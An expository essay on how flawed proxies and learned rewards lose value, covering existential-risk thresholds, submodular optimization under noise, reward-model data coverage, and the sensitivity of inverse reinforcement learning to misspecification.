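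A low limit on the value of humanity's own contribution can make the standard much easier to meet, but not if harms count separately. If a utopia around one star is already more than halfway to the limit, and harms count as heavily as goods, then one star's worth of harm removes more than half of the achievable value. A civilization spread over 10²² stars would have to keep harm below about one part in 10²². Subtracting harms from goods before applying the limit avoids this. Oddly, though, if goods and harms cancelled exactly across millions of galaxies, so that the whole was no better than extinction, adding a single utopia around one star would turn it into a mostly great future.

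These arguments give some reason to doubt that small errors in values are harmless on a cosmic scale, but they do not show that a future with a low score would be bad to live in. In a *Better Futures* discussion thread, Fin Moorhouse warns that describing a future's value as a tiny fraction makes it sound barren, even though the present world with all its harm and pain removed might also score very low.

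Someone unsure which theory is right might average the fractions. In the essay's example, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones, so someone equally confident in all three would get an average of 0.53. Averaging assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every theory, and Moorhouse and MacAskill give a good reason to reject that. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. For anyone averaging this way, the discovery would have made any given benefit a billion times less important on the unbounded view, only because the best future had improved.

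Other ways of comparing theories can reverse a decision, so the problem of choosing a scale also arises between theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a cautious plan with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, and an ambitious one with a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Averaging fractions makes the ambitious plan far worse than extinction. Another method, which compares the theories in pairs and looks for outcomes whose value they agree on, makes the ambitious plan much better than the cautious one.

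### When a threshold is better

Under a threshold measure, an outcome succeeds if it is good enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb of this kind, called Maxipok, under which anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He defines existential risk as a threat of premature extinction or of the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. A threshold can be applied without knowing how good the best outcome is. Rescaling the values of outcomes also doesn't change which ones pass, as long as their order is preserved and the threshold is rescaled in the same way.

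Ignoring differences above the line loses little if futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and the other nearly as good as possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls this assumption Dichotomy and argues against it. One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilization will keep improving until it is nearly ideal. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments about it. A second defence is that value has a low upper limit, which most surviving civilizations would approach. This defence fails if harm has no lower limit, because futures could then range from slightly bad to horrific.

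The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times better than typical uses, so a civilization either finds it or achieves almost nothing. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on the premise but argues that the conclusion doesn't follow. If groups that pursue the best use control 30% of the stars, the future achieves about 30% of its potential even if everyone else's share is worthless. This is a strong reply if a few large groups divide space. With a vast number of groups, the total value might be similar in most futures, which would again produce something like a cluster.

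If Dichotomy is false, a threshold can recommend the worse option. Suppose a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but permanently make the future 5% worse. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value if people do avoid it, with the subscript b for doing nothing and x for the proposed action. The gain from acting is

$$(P_x-P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x-K_b)$$

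With K_b = 1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the world government lowers expected value by 0.04. It passes the threshold test because that test leaves out the second term. The government would be worth having only if it removed more than 5 percentage points of risk.

The second term matters most when survivors are likely to achieve little. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be, though he has since changed his estimate. If the figure were 1% and the chance of survival 80%, raising that chance to 90% would add 0.001 to expected value, while raising the figure to 2% would add 0.008. If survivors could instead expect 90% of the best, the same increase in survival would add 0.09, while raising the 90% to 100% would add 0.08.

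A threshold is still the better standard when people agree on what to avoid but not on what would be best. The three theories in the averaging example disagree by a factor of 8,000 about how close common-sense utopia comes to the best future, but all three prefer it to extinction. A threshold is also useful when a reward function covers only part of what matters. A trading system that achieves 95% of the best expected profit might earn 5% less every day, or it might have a one in 20 chance of bankrupting the firm and earning nothing. If the reward function counts only profit, the ratio is the same in both cases, but a limit on the chance of bankruptcy can rule out the second.

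This advantage depends on defining failure as an identifiable event, such as bankruptcy or extinction. Bostrom's broader definition of existential catastrophe also includes any permanent and drastic loss of potential, and to decide whether a loss is drastic, we have to compare it with what was possible. On the unbounded view, common-sense utopia achieves only 0.01% of the value of the best feasible future, so a permanent one would arguably count as an existential catastrophe.

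## Is the proxy close everywhere, or only on average?

Under any measure of success, the loss from a flawed proxy depends on where its errors lie. The bounds that suggest small errors cause little loss require the proxy to be close to the true reward in every situation, not just on average. Computer scientists have studied both kinds of error in problems like the city's choice of clinic sites. They found that learning a function well on average can be useless for optimizing it, and that even errors that are small everywhere can prevent any practical search from finding a good solution.

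### Small errors everywhere

A function that gives every set of items a value is submodular if it has diminishing returns, so that an item adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set containing it. In symbols, for any set S inside a set T and any item i outside T,

$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T)$$

The number of households that clinics serve is submodular. In the example with three sites, site B serves 50 households on its own but adds only 24 once site A is open. A function like this, which counts what a collection of sets covers, is called a coverage function. The greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee holds for every submodular function that starts at zero and never falls as items are added.

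The rule for proportional errors multiplied that 63% by (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). This worked for the city because counts from a register of addresses are a coverage function, so the greedy algorithm reaches 63% of the best total on the register. But a proxy within 1% of a submodular function might not be submodular, and then the greedy algorithm may not reach 63% of the proxy's best total.

Horel and Singer (2016), in *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions*, ask how large the error can be. They assume that the proxy is within a factor of 1 ± ε of a submodular function on every set, and that an algorithm must choose k items out of n. They prove that the greedy algorithm still achieves a constant ratio, meaning one that doesn't shrink as the problem grows, if ε is at most a small constant divided by k. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven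 Optimization*, give a bound of this kind for the true value. With ρ = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), the greedy algorithm achieves at least this fraction of the optimum:

$$\frac{\rho/k}{1-\rho\,(1-1/k)}\left(1-\rho^{k}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{k}\right)$$

| Error ε | 10 items chosen | 100 items chosen | 1,000 items chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
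| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The guarantee depends almost entirely on k times ε. A single item typically contributes about 1/k of the total, so an error larger than that in the total can hide the difference between a good item and a worthless one.

Horel and Singer show with an example that the greedy algorithm really can fail beyond 1/k. Suppose a country can open 1,050 clinics. It has 50 large sites that would serve 2,000 households each, 1,000 medium sites that would serve 1,000 each and 1,000 tiny sites that would serve one each, with no overlap. The proxy is exact, except that it undercounts by 1,000 any selection with all 50 large sites and exactly one medium site. Such a selection serves at least 101,000 households, so the error is below 1%. The greedy algorithm opens the large sites, after which a medium site appears to add nothing and a tiny site appears to add one household. It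 therefore spends the rest of its budget on tiny sites and serves 101,000 households instead of 1.1 million. (In the published version the undercount applies only when no tiny site is open, so the algorithm would escape after opening one. Extending the undercount repairs the example.)

A planner who tried sites two at a time would avoid this trap, because two medium sites together show their full value. But Horel and Singer also prove that when the error is somewhat larger, above about 1/√n, no practical algorithm can guarantee a good result. Here is an example based on their construction for coverage functions.

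A company gives free samples to 100,000 people out of a million. The same 10,000 people hear about the product no matter who receives the samples. The million also includes 100,000 well-connected people, each of whom would, if given a sample, tell one person who would not otherwise hear of the product. The company doesn't know who the well-connected people are. The best plan gives every sample to a well-connected person and reaches 110,000 people. A random group of recipients includes about 10,000 well-connected people and reaches about 20,000 people.

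Now suppose the proxy predicts 10,000 plus a tenth of the number of recipients whenever that is within 5% of the truth, and otherwise predicts the truth. It is then within 5% of the truth for every possible group. But if the company chooses a group without knowing who is well connected, the proxy will use this formula unless the group's reach is more than ten standard deviations from the average. The formula depends only on the size of the group, so the company learns nothing from it about whom to choose next. After any feasible number of tries, the company will still have a group that reaches about 20,000 people, 18% as many as the best group.

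The best group still gets the proxy's highest score, which is correct at 110,000. *Submodular Optimization under Noise* (Hassidim and Singer, 2016) points out that, in general, anyone who could score every possible set would still get the guarantee for exact search, which is 90% with a 5% error. The earlier bounds on the loss from small errors are therefore correct, but they assume a search that nobody can carry out. The company ends up with an ordinary group of recipients, not a harmful one. This kind of failure makes a system less useful than its proxy would allow, which is different from the problem Goodhart's law describes.

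The size of the problem affects how much these limits matter. For 10,000 items, 1/√n is 1%, and for a million it is 0.1%. In the precise theorem, β is a parameter between 0 and ½. If the error is at least 1/n^(½ − β), any algorithm that scores fewer than exponentially many sets gets at most 2/n^(β/2) of the best value on some proxy. The proof sets the number of items chosen to k = n^(1 − β/2). With a million items and β = 0.2, k is about 250,000 and the error is 1.6%, but the theorem rules out only a guarantee of more than about half the best value. For coverage functions, Horel and Singer prove the same limit from a larger error, about 1/n^(1/3), which is 1% for a million items.

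Hassidim and Singer prove a harsher limit for a fixed percentage error. When k is somewhat larger than √n, no practical algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/√n of the optimum, or about a thousandth for a million items. Splitting the items into groups of √n and taking the group with the highest score achieves nearly that much.

These limits aren't a problem for a city that has to choose 10 clinics from 10,000 sites. In that case 1/√n is 1%, and the greedy algorithm still guarantees 59% of the optimum with an error of 1%. When k is large, the greedy algorithm can fail for errors between 1/k and 1/√n, and these theorems don't show whether another method would work.

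More structure in the true function also helps. The curvature c of a submodular function is the largest fraction of stand-alone value that any item can lose when everything else is already chosen. Horel and Singer show that scoring each item separately and taking the top k gives at least (1 − c)(1 − ε)²/(1 + ε)² of the best proxy score, however many items there are. If no item can lose more than a fifth of its value and the error ε is 10%, the guarantee is 54%. The company's problem had far more curvature, because the first person to receive a sample reached 10,000 people, and later recipients could not add those people again.

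### Random errors

The errors in the company's proxy all pull predictions towards the average. Hassidim and Singer show that good approximation ratios are possible again if the errors are random instead. In their model, the proxy multiplies the true value of each set by an independent random number. Scoring the same set again gives the same answer, so repeated scoring doesn't average out the noise.

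The plain greedy algorithm still fails under this noise. Bhawalkar, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *A Unified Approach to Submodular Maximization Under Noise* that its ratio shrinks towards zero, because with many candidates it tends to pick one whose proxy value is too high by chance. Hassidim and Singer fix this by averaging over similar sets. When the company may choose many items, for example, they reserve a few, add each candidate to every subset of the reserved items, and score the candidate by the average proxy value of the resulting sets. Ten reserved items have 1,024 subsets, so averaging reduces the noise by a factor of about 32. Diminishing returns ensure that the averages still carry useful information about the candidate. The resulting algorithms get arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/e if k is more than 2, the problem is large and extreme errors are rare enough.

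Bhawalkar and colleagues generalize this with a method that converts any algorithm that loses little when every score has a small error into one that tolerates random noise and has almost the same ratio. They recover a ratio of 1 − 1/e for constraints more complicated than a limit on the number of items, and ½ for submodular functions whose value can fall as items are added.

Averaging helps because the errors on similar sets are independent. Hassidim and Singer relax this a little by showing that, when k is large enough, errors on sets that differ by up to about √k items can depend on each other in any way, as long as errors on sets that differ by more are independent. An error that comes from a shared feature would not meet this condition. For instance, if a reward model overrates long answers, it will overrate most paraphrases of a long answer, and averaging over them will not remove the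 error.

### Predicting well and choosing well

The company could evaluate its proxy on any group, but often the only information about the true function is a fixed set of past results. In *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) ask whether data good enough to learn a function are also good enough to optimize it.

Their standard for learning comes from Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, who call it "probably mostly approximately correct", or PMAC. A learner sees the values of sets drawn at random from some distribution D and produces an estimate f̂ of the true function f. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data it happened to see,

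$$\Pr_{S\sim D}\left[\hat f(S)\le f(S)\le \alpha \hat f(S)\right]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

"Approximately" refers to the factor α, which limits how wrong an estimate may be on most sets. "Mostly" refers to ε, the share of sets on which the estimate may be wrong by any amount. Balcan and Harvey separate the two because a moderate error everywhere and a huge error in a few places can have the same average.

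Coverage functions are easy to learn by this standard, for any distribution and any α below 1. They are also easy to optimize to within 63% of the best possible value if you can look up the value of any set. But Balkanski and colleagues prove that, whatever distribution the samples come from, no method that uses only a feasible number of samples can guarantee more than a fraction 2^(−c√(log n)) of the optimum, for some positive constant c. This fraction goes to zero as n grows, though more slowly than any negative power of n.

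A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the company now has 1,000 free samples for a million people. Ten clubs have 1,000 members each, and nobody outside the clubs spreads the word. In nine of the clubs, the first ten recipients each reach one new person and any others reach nobody new. In the tenth club, every recipient reaches a new person. The best plan gives all the samples to the tenth club and reaches 1,000 people.

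The company has records of past campaigns, each with 1,000 recipients chosen at random. On average, a campaign included one member of each club, and the chance that it included more than ten members of any of the nine ordinary clubs was about one in ten million. The rule "count the club members" therefore predicts the result of nearly every campaign exactly. But the rule is the same whichever club is special, so the company can't tell from the records which one it is. If it spreads its samples evenly, it reaches 100 people through the special club and 90 through the others, which is 19% of the most it could reach. No other plan has a better worst case, because some club must receive 100 samples or fewer, and that club may be the special one.

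Larger campaigns would reveal the special club in this example. Balkanski and colleagues prevent this by adding "masking elements". Any sample large enough to contain many members of a club also contains enough outsiders to reach everyone on their own, so its value gives no information about the clubs. The club example is submodular but not quite a coverage function, and much of their proof consists of building coverage functions that behave similarly.

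Unlimited computing power would not help here, because the data do not contain the answer. The learned rule passes its test because the test uses campaigns like those in the records, but the best campaign puts 1,000 samples into one club and looks like none of them. In the earlier free-sample problem, by contrast, the proxy pointed to the right answer, and the difficulty was finding it.

Qian and colleagues review similar results for other functions that are easy to optimize when known, including convex functions, whose bowl shape lets a search reach the minimum by going downhill. For some families of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, a learner can make its average error arbitrarily small, but no method working from samples can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than ½ above the minimum.

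Better data can avoid the problem. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) assumes that each sample shows which elements a set covers, not just how many. In the club example, the company would have the names of the people each campaign reached. This information is enough to reach a constant ratio under some conditions on how the samples are drawn.

Accuracy everywhere would also be enough. Balkanski and colleagues call a function recoverable if one can learn every value to within a factor of 1 ± 1/n², where n is the number of items. For 10,000 items, that means one part in 100 million. Qian and colleagues argue that this is far more accuracy than optimization requires, and prove that the estimate only has to be accurate on the solutions the optimizer evaluates. When choosing sites for 10 clinics from 100 candidates, for example, the greedy algorithm scores only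 955 sets of sites, and the bound in the table above requires accuracy only on those. But the estimate itself determines which sets the algorithm scores, so one can check them after a run, but it is hard to be sure in advance that the data cover them.

### Data coverage

Rewards learned from data raise the same problem. A developer can measure a reward model's average error on answers from the reference policy, but training the system to maximize the learned reward makes it favour other answers. The average error can understate the loss by more when data coverage is poor, meaning that the data poorly represent the answers the optimized system will give.

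The size of this effect takes only a few lines to derive. Take a single prompt, and suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer with probability 1/C. Only differences in score affect which answer ranks highest, so we can shift the proxy until its error averages zero under the reference policy. If the error on that one answer is d, the errors on the others must average −d/(C − 1) to balance it. The mean squared error σ² is then at least

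$$\frac{1}{C}\,d^2+\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{d^2}{(C-1)^2}=\frac{d^2}{C-1}$$

so the error on that answer is at most σ√(C − 1). A system that picks the highest-scoring answer can lose this much by overrating its choice and as much again by underrating the best answer. If the reference policy gives both with probability at least 1/C, then

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;2\,\sigma\sqrt{C-1}$$

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves this for many prompts, using an average of C over them. For a policy that always gives the rare answer, C − 1 is the χ² divergence from the reference policy.

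Suppose a good answer is worth 1 and a bad one 0, but the proxy scores them 1 and 1.01, so the system always gives the bad answer and loses 1. If the reference policy gives the bad answer once in 100 tries, the mean absolute error is about 0.01 and σ is about 0.1. If it does so once in 10,000 tries, these fall to about 0.0001 and 0.01, but the system still loses 1.

Poor coverage can multiply errors without limit. If each of the 20 words in an answer has a probability of ½ under the reference policy, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million, and √C is about 1,000. Twenty more such words multiply √C by another 1,000. This factor disappears if the error is at most ε everywhere. For agents that act on estimates of each state's value, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a bound of 2γε/(1 − γ), almost the same as the earlier one for rewards. With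 γ = 0.99, the bound is 198ε, however rarely the data include the states the agent visits.

A lower average error doesn't necessarily lead to better choices, even with good coverage. We can restate an example from Lee and colleagues in terms of patients. Half of the patients are mildly ill and would score 0.75 on a recovery scale with treatment B. The other half are severely ill and would score 0 with B. Every patient would score 0.125 higher with treatment A. Doctors give A to a quarter of the mildly ill patients and three quarters of the severely ill ones, so the average score is 0.31 among patients who receive A and 0.56 among those who receive B.

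A model that ignores severity and predicts these two averages has a mean squared error of 0.11. A model that predicts 0.125 for A and 0 for B has an error of 0.28, although it is exactly right about the benefit of A. A learner that selects the model with the better fit will therefore select the first, which recommends the wrong treatment for everybody, and data from more patients will only make this more likely.

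Comparing A and B among equally ill patients removes the problem. Reward models trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt have the same advantage, since anything that raises or lowers all the scores for a prompt cancels out. Lee and colleagues tested this using 1,000 prompts and three existing reward models as the source of true scores. With 512 scored answers per training prompt, learning from differences reduced regret by 10% to 24% compared with fitting the scores directly.

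Errors that differ between answers to the same prompt do not cancel, and Lee and colleagues prove that no learning method can always avoid their cost. Suppose a learner has N observations and M candidate reward functions, the best of which has a mean squared error of η. Let R be the largest possible reward. Provided that N is large enough and η small enough, there are problems with coverage C in which the learner's expected regret is at least

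$$\frac{1}{48}\left(\sqrt{C\eta}+R\sqrt{\frac{C\log_2 M}{N}}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose R = 1, C = 100, N is a million and the best candidate's root-mean-square error is 0.01. The construction then has 4,300 prompts, which together make up half of all use. Each prompt has a common answer worth 0.5 and a rare answer worth either 0.36 or 0.64. Every candidate reward scores the two answers equally. The data contain each rare answer about once, and one rating of either 0 or 1 is weak evidence of its true value.

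Guessing on these prompts would lose 0.035 on average, and the proof shows that every learner must lose at least 0.018 for some arrangement of the true values. The upper bound of 2σ√(C − 1) is 0.2, about 11 times the lower bound. Both bounds grow with √C, so poor coverage does multiply average error. The uniform error in this example is 0.14, but a developer who looked only at the average would see 0.01.

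The theorem covers the worst case, in which the number of difficult prompts grows with the amount of data. If the prompts stayed fixed while the data grew, a learner free to look beyond the candidate rewards could eventually work out which rare answers were good.

A system can also be designed to be pessimistic about answers that the data hardly cover. Lee and colleagues analyse a rule that subtracts σ√(C − 1) from each policy's estimated reward, with C computed for that policy. Its regret is at most 2σ√(C* − 1), where C* is the coverage of the best policy alone. In the example with scores of 1 and 1.01, where the bad answer appears once in 100 tries, the rule subtracts about 0.01 from the good answer and about 1 from the bad one, so the system gives the good answer. The same penalty would have ruled out the rare answer even if it had been the better one. To apply the rule, developers need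 to know the reference policy's probabilities and have a reasonable upper limit on σ.

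## Can a reward be inferred from behaviour closely enough?

Reward models learn from scores or comparisons, but people can often show what they want more easily than they can rate it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well, with exact weights for following distance, speed, pedestrians and lane changes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to search for a reward function that would explain the behaviour a person demonstrates.

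### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a driver always uses the left lane of a road where that lane is both the fastest and the quietest. She may value speed, quiet or both. A reward of zero everywhere also fits her behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Watching her on the same road for another year would not show which of these rewards is correct.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) prove in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task if and only if they differ by a constant. If they differ in any other way, one can design a task whose own reward exactly cancels one of them, so that someone with that reward function would be indifferent between all policies while someone with the other would not. A difference that matters will therefore show up in some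 task, though perhaps not the one where the demonstrations took place.

### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng found a guarantee that holds even if the learner never discovers the true reward. They describe each state s by k features φ(s), numbers between 0 and 1 that record, for example, whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(s), and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The return of a policy is then

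$$J(\pi)=w\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\varphi(s_t)\right]$$

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each feature that it accumulates on average. Suppose the learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|J(\tilde\pi)-J(\pi_E)|=|w\cdot(\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu(\pi_E))|\le\|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

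The last step holds because the length of w is at most the sum of the sizes of its weights. The argument holds whichever weights are the true ones.

With γ = 0.99, a feature can total at most 100. Suppose the expert accumulates 90 for keeping a safe distance and 60 for driving in the middle lane, while the learner's policy accumulates 89 and 62. The distance between the two pairs of totals is √5, about 2.24. If the true weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the expert earns 84 and the learner 83.6. If the expert dislikes the middle lane, so that the second weight is −0.2, the expert earns 60 and the learner 58.8.

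To find such a policy, the learner guesses the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats until the margin is at most ε. Some random mixture of the listed policies then comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations, although the final guess at the weights may still be wrong.

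The learner also has to estimate the expert's feature expectations from a limited number of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that the following number is enough for a loss of at most ε with probability 1 − δ:

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

With ten features, a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and 95% confidence, about 12,000 demonstrations are enough to keep the loss to 10 out of 100, and about 1.2 million are enough to keep it to 1. These are worst-case figures, and fewer may be enough in practice.

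If the features don't capture the true reward exactly, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in any state. This is the basic bound on uniform error again, with the same weakness. For example, if the features leave out how much room the driver gives cyclists, a policy can match the expert on all of them and still pass cyclists dangerously close.

The theorem also compares the learner only with the expert, so if the expert's regret is 20, the learner's may be 20 + ε. It applies only to the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. A learner that has attributed the motorist's choice to the wrong feature will pick the wrong lane on a road where the fast lane is the noisy one.

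### Mistakes across many tasks

Amin and colleagues study an agent that works for the same person on one task after another. Each task has a known reward, such as for parallel parking. The person also has an unknown background reward that applies in every task, such as for not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The agent has to do well on the sum of the two rewards.

If the agent can design its own tasks, it can find the background reward by binary search. For each state, it gives the person a choice between staying there, with a known task reward added, and moving to a reference state worth zero. The choice shows whether the state's background reward is above or below the negative of the task reward. One demonstration tests all states at once and halves the range of possible values for each. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations determine each to within 0.001.

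Usually, though, the agent does not choose its tasks. It then keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, that contains every background reward it has not ruled out, and acts on the reward at the centre. If its policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person shows it the best one. That policy beats the agent's under the true reward but not under the reward at the centre, so the agent can discard the half of the ellipsoid where the person's policy does no better than its own. It then replaces the ellipsoid with the smallest one that contains the remaining half.

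Each mistake shrinks the volume by at least a factor of e^(−1/(2(d+1))), but the agent never discards a reward within ε/2 of the true one, so the volume cannot shrink forever. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

For ten unknown weights and a tolerance of 0.01 in average reward per step, this comes to about 1,570 mistakes over the agent's whole life, however many tasks it faces. Making the tolerance ten times stricter adds only about 500 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method must make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

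The agent may never identify the background reward. If the same task repeats, the agent can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more. The theorem limits how often the agent errs but not when or how badly, so a single mistake could be irreversible. The person must also notice every serious mistake and demonstrate an optimal policy each time.

Research on inverse optimization studies the same problem for separate decisions, such as the route a dispatcher picks each morning. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, score each option by known features with d unknown weights, and assume that the expert always picks the option with the highest score. Each decision rules out any weights that would have favoured another option. They analyse a learner that chooses among the weights consistent with all T past decisions. With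 probability 1 − β, the chance that these weights rank some other option above the expert's choice in a new case is at most

$$\frac{2\,(d+\ln(1/\beta))}{T}$$

With ten weights and 1,000 past decisions, the bound is 2.6% at 95% confidence. A learner could meet this standard with weights that rate many options equally, because the expert's choice would then always be among the best. Fatemi and colleagues prevent this by requiring the expert's choices to score higher than the alternatives by a margin. The same bound then applies to the chance that the learner picks a different option from the expert.

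If the learner sees the expert's choice after making each decision, its chance of a mistake on decision t is roughly proportional to d/t. Adding up these chances over T decisions gives total regret of order d log T, so the average regret per decision goes to zero. Two earlier papers, from 2021 and 2025, reached this rate even when an adversary picks the cases. Fatemi and colleagues show that, for a certain class of learning rules, random cases can be just as hard. They construct a problem in which each mistake adds at least 1 to the regret. With ten weights, the expected total regret in this problem is at least 45 after 1,000 decisions and at least 68 after 10,000.

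These results assume that the expert never errs. If the dispatcher picks a bad route even once, the learner can permanently rule out the true weights, because it discards all weights inconsistent with that choice. The ellipsoid method has the same weakness.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

Watching the motorist on a second road, where the fast lane is noisier, would show whether she values speed or quiet. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments in which the expert gives demonstrations. This suits a robotics laboratory that can easily change the weight or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

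Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward weights. After that, it repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain. With n rounds of m demonstrations each, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss in a new environment is at most of order

$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{n\,m}+g_\perp B^2$$

Here d_U is the number of independent directions in weight space that the training environments can reveal, and d⋆ is a similar number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The weights have size at most B. The quantity g_⊥ measures how strongly the best behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no training environment reveals.

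The first term is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so it falls faster than most statistical errors. The error in the weights is inversely proportional only to the square root of that number, but when this error is small, the loss is proportional to its square, as in the toy model of value near its maximum.

The second term doesn't shrink with more demonstrations. If the fast lane is also the quiet one on every training road, they won't show whether the motorist values speed or quiet. This term is zero for the training environments themselves, and the rate does not depend on how many there are. Cycling through 100 environments of which only one is informative wastes 99% of the demonstrations, while the active method soon stops choosing the uninformative ones.

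The theorem requires a finite set of states, a reward that is linear in known features, and an expert whose choices are noisily optimal with a known amount of noise. It also requires an initial phase long enough to make the rough estimate reliable, and nobody can compute that length without knowing the true reward. In the experiments, Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for this phase, and they also tested a version without it.

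In one experiment, the learner saw 100 demonstrations from ten randomly generated environments. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 new environments. The table shows its worst loss in those, in hundredths of a unit of reward, both when the training environments all differed from each other to a similar degree and when some were much more unusual than others.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
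|---|---|---|
| Active from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Initial phase, then active | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment only | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Active selection helps most when a few environments carry information that the others lack. In a set of 100 mazes, the version without an initial phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the squares within reach are all worth the same. The theorem does not cover the version that did best, so the experiments are better evidence for the selection rule than for the bound.

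### When people do not act as the model assumes

All these methods need a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward leads to behaviour. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. A higher β means more consistent choices. Real people are more complicated than this, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out how wrong a behavioural model can be before the inferred reward is far from the true one. They measure how far apart two rewards are with a STARC distance, which is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for most pairs.

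They prove that the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates an error only if people still behave exactly as the model predicts for some slightly different reward. A wrong β is harmless by this test. Suppose two options have values of 1 and 0 and a person has a β of 2, so she picks the better option 88% of the time. An observer who assumes a β of 1 will infer that the values differ by 2. All the inferred rewards double, and no ranking changes. (This could still cause trouble if someone then added the inferred reward to a task reward of known size, as Amin and colleagues do.)

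Errors about the environment are far more dangerous. In a version of one of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person crosses an icy square. When she steps right, she is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work in the same way. Consider two possible reward functions:

| Movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
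| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On ice, a step to the right earns 1 on average under either reward, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 is also 1. A step to the left earns −1, and a step up or down earns 0. A person with reward A therefore behaves identically to a person with reward B.

An observer who doesn't notice the ice will conclude that the person likes moving straight right. Suppose an assistant then acts on this conclusion on dry ground, where nobody slips. If the true reward is A, the assistant earns 1 at every step. If the true reward is B, it loses 1 at every step, which is the worst any policy could do, while moving left would have earned 1.

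Even if the person slips on only 1% of steps, changing the diagonal rewards in reward B from 2 and −2 to 199 and −199 makes A and B indistinguishable again. Skalse and Abate prove that, for almost any sensible behavioural model, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed environment can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more.

The same is provably true of the discount factor. A gain of 99 now and a loss of 100 at the next step cancel out for someone with a discount factor of 0.99, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether her reward includes them. With a discount factor of 0.98, the same pair is worth 1, and larger pairs in the same ratio can outweigh everything else in the reward.

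Errors in the observed behaviour can matter too, even if the model is right. Someone with a β of 1 who values one option 0.01 above another chooses it 50.25% of the time. If she valued it 0.01 below the other, she would choose it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in measuring how often she chooses it could therefore reverse the inferred ranking.

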